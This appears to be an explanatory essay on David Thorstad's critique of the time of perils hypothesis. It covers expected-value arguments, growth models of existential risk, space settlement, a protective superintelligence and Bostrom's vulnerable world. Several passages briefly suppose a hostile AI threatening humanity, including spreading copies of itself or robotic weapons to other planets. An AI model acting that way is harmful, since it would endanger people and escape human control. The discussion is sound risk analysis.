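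Thorstad makes a similar correction to a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction is better than spending it on a reliable health project if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumes instead that each colony needs a thousand years to fill up before it sends out settlers. This slows the expansion twentyfold and lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

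Forecasts of human birth rates may be of little use for predicting the population of a future with digital minds. Thorstad acknowledges that people could program digital populations to value expansion, so these populations might come much closer than human ones to the number that space can support. This possibility is hard to dismiss if AI takes off within decades.

### Is a small chance of safety enough?

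Thorstad's 2022 paper concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", and *High risk, low reward* calls the arguments for it inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that neither verdict refutes the astronomical value thesis. In a passage that Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Chappell writes, "What matters is whether any credible model entails extremely high stakes." An expected value is an average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probability, so an unlikely possibility can account for most of it if enough is at stake.

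Suppose we are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and give a 1% chance to a peril of two centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth:

0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v ≈ 1.7v

This is 17 times what the cut would be worth if the danger were certain to continue, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance. The value is still hardly astronomical, but with the same 1% chance it would rise to about 16,000v if the risk in the safe period were one in 100 million per century.

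For the same reason, putting an average risk into Thorstad's formula is a mistake. If the long-run risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01% per century, the average is about 10%, and a future with that risk is worth 9v. But as in Mogensen's correction to MacAskill's prior, we have to average last. Calculating the future's value at each risk and then averaging the two values gives an expected value of about 5,000v. Chappell argues in *X-risk agnosticism* that the case for taking existential risk seriously is less sensitive to particular objections once we allow for uncertainty about which model is right.

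Thorstad (2025) calls this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that it gives the hypothesis a probability large enough to matter without offering new evidence for it. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He argues that nobody should give this scenario a 1% chance just because it would be very bad, and he would not hesitate to put it below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

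He also thinks the time of perils hypothesis is more demanding than it looks. The version that supports very high values combines several claims:

- Existential risk is now very high, perhaps 10% to 20% this century.
- It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
- It will become 10,000 to 100,000 times lower.
- It will stay that low, without exception, for perhaps a million or a billion years.

Thorstad says it is not obvious that all of this together deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 1 in 10¹⁵.

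Thorstad's other answer is that longtermists cannot keep using the same reply. They also face doubts about how many people will live, whether the future will be good and whether it is rational to pursue tiny chances of huge rewards. If they answer three such doubts by giving their preferred view a 1% chance each time, the expected value is divided by a million, provided the doubts are independent. Each such answer also lowers the probability of success, and the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring probabilities below about one in two quadrillion. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill answer that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from AI, but Thorstad thinks that adding enough uncertain assumptions could still push the probability of the best scenarios below Monton's threshold.

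In a comment on Thorstad's post, Chappell says that his 1% was meant to illustrate how expected value works. He considers the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. One clear difference is that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction and many people will work to prevent it, whereas nobody is trying to bring about endless carols. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that superintelligence may be a danger humanity faces only once, rather than every century.

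Chappell is right that knowing a hypothesis is unlikely isn't enough to determine its effect on expected value. In the worked example, the possibility of lasting safety contributes more than everything else once its probability exceeds about 1 in 1,600. At 1 in 10¹⁵, it would contribute almost nothing unless the safe future were vastly larger than the one in the example. As Thorstad points out, we can't use expected value theory to choose between these probabilities. The choice depends on whether anything could reduce existential risk that far and keep it there.

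## Would the danger fall after a takeoff?

People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Later technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the danger will rise, as Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward*. Anyone who expects the danger to fall has to explain what will reduce it faster than new inventions increase it. The main suggestions are greater wisdom, greater wealth, settlements in space and advanced AI.

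### Growing wiser

Carl Sagan believed that humanity was in danger because it had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Ord agrees, writing in *The Precipice* that humanity's wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which could mature by acquiring virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. A civilisation might become more patient even if its members did not, for example by giving future generations a formal voice in government.

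Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow quickly, or how much safer it would make us. Suppose a country with a twentieth of the world's population began acting for everyone. It would have twenty times as many people to protect, so at best it would treat existential risk as twenty times as important. Even if this cut the risk twentyfold, from 20% to 1% per century, humanity could expect to last only about a hundred more centuries. Greater patience might not help enough either, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

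*Ord on the precipice that faces us*, a blog post, quotes Ord's prediction that within a few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future. The high risk would end in both cases. His argument therefore gives us reason to think that a long future would have to be a safe one, but not that humanity will get one. A fast takeoff would make Sagan's problem worse at first, because wisdom would fall even further behind technology.

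### Growing richer

Some economists think that pollution follows an environmental Kuznets curve: it rises as a country industrialises, then falls once its people are rich enough to value clean air above more goods. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), then at Columbia University, argued that existential risk could follow the same curve. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis.

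Aschenbrenner later developed a new version with Phil Trammell. In the main model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the risk depends on technology and on how much society gives up for safety:

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which determines how much society could consume, and x is the share of this that it does consume. Society gives up the rest by paying for protection or by banning risky products. The exponent α measures how steeply technology raises the risk, and β how steeply restraint lowers it. (These letters are unrelated to those in the models of AI research.)

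Survival depends on two conditions. First, β must be larger than α. Suppose β is 2 and α is 1, and technology doubles while consumption stays the same. Doubling A doubles the risk, but x halves, which divides the risk by four, so overall the risk falls by half. If β were smaller than α, the risk would rise even if people spent all the gains from new technology on safety.

Second, additional consumption must lose its value quickly enough. Economists describe this with another exponent, γ, where doubling consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^γ. Giving up 1% of consumption costs a rich society more dollars than a poor one, but each dollar matters less. If γ is 1, these effects cancel. If γ is above 1, the sacrifice gets easier as society gets richer, and the risk falls fast enough that humanity might never suffer a man-made catastrophe. If γ is 1 or less, such a catastrophe is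 certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a typical estimate.

In their example, the risk is about 0.1% a year today, rises for another 25 years or so and then declines slowly, by about 0.4% a year in the long run. By their equations, it would take roughly 1,800 years from its peak to fall to one in a million per year, or 0.01% per century, the level in Thorstad's safest case. This period of danger is much longer than the two centuries that gave the largest values in his table, but humanity still has about a 65% chance of surviving because the risk is lower than he assumed and keeps falling.

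In this example, faster growth makes survival more likely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), discussing Aschenbrenner's earlier model, explains that the risk each year is higher, but there are fewer risky years before society is rich enough to put safety first. If technology advanced ten times as fast from now on, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations would give at least a 96% chance of survival. A fast takeoff would therefore seem to improve our chances.

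One of Thorstad's doubts about Aschenbrenner's original model was that it made consumption the source of danger, while people who fear engineered plagues or superintelligence are worried about technology itself. The newer model largely resolves this objection by having technology raise the risk directly.

His second doubt, that work on safety can create dangers of its own, is harder to answer. For example, someone could use an asteroid deflection system to steer an asteroid towards Earth, so Ord thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea. The newer model assumes that β is larger than α, which means society can produce enough safety. That assumption might be false if protective technologies were often dangerous.

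Thorstad also doubts that governments would spend the right amount on preventing global catastrophes. A country that pays for prevention bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could make faster growth more dangerous.

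A fast takeoff would make their assumptions about policy especially hard to meet. In their model, the government adjusts its safety measures immediately and correctly as technology advances, but real governments could still be debating one generation of AI when the next arrives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, describes a related failure. If a transformative AI's values become fixed before people realise that growth is increasing the danger, the AI may underestimate the risk and never take measures against it.

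The result also depends on whether danger comes from having a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, or from introducing it, which they call transition risk. Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, so getting through the nuclear age sooner reduces the total risk. Superintelligence might be dangerous mainly when people first build it.

Suppose humanity introduces the same inventions twice as fast. If this doubles the yearly danger, the total danger is unchanged, because the inventions arrive in half as many years. If the yearly danger rises only 1.4-fold, the total falls by about 30%. If the yearly danger quadruples, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, the total doubles.

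Good policy can make speed less dangerous, especially when one measure protects against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases does this, whereas safety equipment has to be bought separately for each laboratory. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version, concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may well be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it does not show that a takeoff lasting months would be slow enough to be safe.

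### Spreading out through space

If humanity lived on many planets, no asteroid or supervolcano could kill everyone. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to settle space for this reason. Suppose there were ten self-sufficient settlements, each with a 20% chance of destruction per century. If the disasters were independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about 1 in 10 million. But if there were also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that destroyed every settlement, the risk of extinction would be about 1% per century, even if people built more settlements.

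Thorstad argues that the disasters most likely to end humanity are of the second kind. Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Most of his total of one in six comes from AI and engineered diseases. Thorstad doubts that a few settlers on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to control Earth, and he thinks people who could release a deadly pathogen on Earth could probably send it to another planet. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they would take many millennia to build.

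In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Rendall replies that only some settlements would have to survive. Distance would make war between planets difficult and perhaps pointless. A hostile AI could send a copy of itself as a signal, but somebody would have to receive and run it. Some groups might leave Earth because they feared such dangers, then refuse all contact with other planets. Others might defend themselves with AI of their own, or give up modern technology.

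Readers of Rendall's essay objected that an AI would not need anyone's cooperation to send a robotic weapon, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. They added that people on an inhospitable planet probably couldn't give up modern technology, since they would need it to stay alive, and that more settlements would mean more places where someone might invent a weapon that could threaten the whole galaxy. Rendall thinks defenders would have the advantage over such distances, and that few attackers would bother to hunt down isolated settlements. This gives isolated settlements some chance of lasting, but does not show that they would be founded soon enough to end the present danger.

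A fast takeoff could bring space settlement forward by centuries, which would weaken Thorstad's objection about timing. But the settlements would come only after people had built extremely powerful AI, so they could not protect humanity during the takeoff itself. They might be most useful later. If AI removed nearly all man-made danger, natural disasters would make up a much larger share of the remaining danger, and living on many planets would reduce the risk from them.

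### A superintelligent protector

Many people who expect a fast takeoff think AI will end the danger. A superintelligence that shared human goals could watch for engineered pathogens, develop vaccines within days and help countries verify that rivals were keeping treaties. It might also find ways to stop anyone from building a hostile superintelligence. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be an AI, a world government that used AI, or one country that had overtaken all the others.

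Getting safely through the AI transition would not by itself give humanity a long future. If AI accounts for about ten percentage points of Ord's one-in-six risk estimate, the other dangers amount to about 7%. If these stayed at 7% per century after a successful takeoff, humanity could expect to last only about 14 more centuries. The AI would therefore have to reduce the dangers unrelated to AI, by about 700-fold to reach Thorstad's safest case.

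The friendly superintelligence would also have to protect everyone, since one country could not stay safe if another could release a pathogen that spread worldwide. Rendall adds in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that the protection would have to last. Suppressing all other dangers for a century would do little for the distant future if they returned afterwards. Some danger from AI might remain unless the friendly superintelligence had a permanent advantage over every competitor.

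*High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside in a footnote, because it raises questions about AI that Thorstad thinks are difficult to address in a single paper. He replied to it in October 2025 on the podcast Into AI Safety, in the episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He said that people often tell him they can worry about existential risk without believing in a singularity, but then expect AI to become intelligent enough to remove nearly every danger. He argued that they are relying on the singularity after all, unless they have another explanation of how AI would gain such powers.

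Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis supports this reply. He argues that if superintelligence emerges slowly, other projects have more time to compete, so a single AI is less likely to dominate the world. He makes this point against predictions that AI will destroy humanity, but it applies equally to predictions that one AI will protect humanity.

The reply doesn't defeat every version of the argument. AI could improve vaccines or the monitoring of laboratories without becoming infinitely intelligent, and several cooperating countries could use it without a singleton. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone on Earth already believes that AI could become extraordinarily powerful, so they can reasonably expect a friendly version to be powerful too. But an AI that could destroy humanity might still fail to protect it, because destruction has to succeed only once,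 while protection requires preventing every catastrophe for as long as people exist.

### Dangerous inventions arriving together

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Even if nearly everyone were peaceful, a few people would be enough to destroy many cities.

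Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is more precise. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" unless humanity sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition" (quoted in the forum post *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*). In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its shared problems, and people's motives vary so much that some will want to cause destruction.

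"Devastation" here includes disasters from which humanity might recover. According to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's article, either the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade would count. So the hypothesis could be true even if extinction remained unlikely. But repeated devastation, or one black ball much worse than this minimum, could keep existential risk high.

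A fast takeoff would pack many inventions into a short time. Suppose that humanity makes a hundred major inventions per century before the takeoff, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being ruinous. The chance of ruin is then about 10% per century. If a takeoff fits ten centuries of invention into a decade, the chance of ruin in that decade is about 63%. At the old pace, humanity would face the same total risk over a thousand years, but would have far more time to prepare for each invention.

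A takeoff would also bring defences sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that advancing vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. The order matters because a vaccine factory that opens a year after an engineered plague would be too late to save many victims.

AI that obeys its users would not solve this problem, and might make it worse. Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies. An AI could carry out a murderous instruction while staying under its user's control. Nielsen therefore thinks much of the work on making AI do what people want also speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A protective superintelligence would have to refuse some instructions and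 stop people from getting the same help elsewhere.

If the number of possible major inventions is limited, a takeoff might use up most of them and end the danger of discovering new ones. But a dangerous discovery remains dangerous as long as people know how to use it. If anyone could make a bomb at home, the world would need protection from such bombs long after the last scientific breakthrough. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, a takeoff might end transition risk but leave a permanent state risk.

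### Protection and permanent control

Bostrom thinks comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of dangerous inventions. According to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, this protection is a reason to want them, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Bostrom also discusses their costs.

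Measures that protect against these dangers could also destroy the future they were supposed to save. A dictator who used AI to watch everyone might prevent every plague and nuclear war. But if the dictatorship were bad enough and never ended, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Suppose a takeoff has a 20% chance of ending in extinction, a 30% chance of ending in permanent tyranny and a 50% chance of ending in a safe society that is free to choose its future. Existential risk includes permanent tyranny as well as extinction, so humanity has a 50% chance of getting through safely. That chance would be 80% if only extinction counted.

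Ord's plan for humanity is meant to avoid this outcome. *What is existential security?*, a post about *The Precipice*, describes three phases. Humanity would first make itself safe, then spend a long time reflecting on what kind of future would be best, and only then work to achieve it. The first phase must therefore leave the important choices open.

One way to do this might be to restrict protective AI to a few tasks, such as preventing people from making certain pathogens, and to divide control of it among many institutions. Later generations could still change their laws, religions and ways of life, and could revise the list of forbidden technologies as they learned more.

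But a society that can change everything can also dismantle its protection. If there is a 1% chance per century that people will do this, the protection will last about a hundred centuries on average. To get the risk down to 0.01% per century, the protection would have to be much more secure, unless people could restore it before anything terrible happened. A free society that wants to be that safe may have to make at least a few rules almost impossible to repeal. This is also a form of lock-in, though much narrower than fixing a whole system of government or morality.

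### What a fast takeoff would have to achieve

A fast takeoff supports the time of perils hypothesis only if all of the following are true:

1. The takeoff will come soon, and existential risk will be high while it lasts.
2. Humanity has a reasonable chance of surviving it, and the danger from AI will not keep returning.
3. AI will make humanity much safer from other dangers too, including technologies that arrive during the takeoff.
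4. This protection will work in time, cover the whole world and last for an extremely long period.
5. The protection will not itself destroy most of what makes the future valuable.

The speed of the takeoff mainly affects the first two. Thorstad requires the peril to be short, and a danger that passed within a few years would meet that requirement much better than one that lasted for centuries. But a rapid takeoff would also leave less time to make AI safe or to build defences before people needed them. The last three depend more on what AI can eventually do, and on who controls it, than on how quickly it develops, so a takeoff over thirty years could satisfy them just as well.

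Rendall thinks it reasonable to give a 5% or 10% chance that AI, space settlement or some unforeseen development will ensure humanity's long-term survival, though he describes this as his subjective judgement. If each of the last four conditions had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 6%. That would make lasting safety after a fast takeoff unlikely, as Thorstad believes. But in the earlier example, the possibility of lasting safety began to dominate the value of reducing risk once its chance reached 1 in 1,600, and 6% is about a hundred times that.
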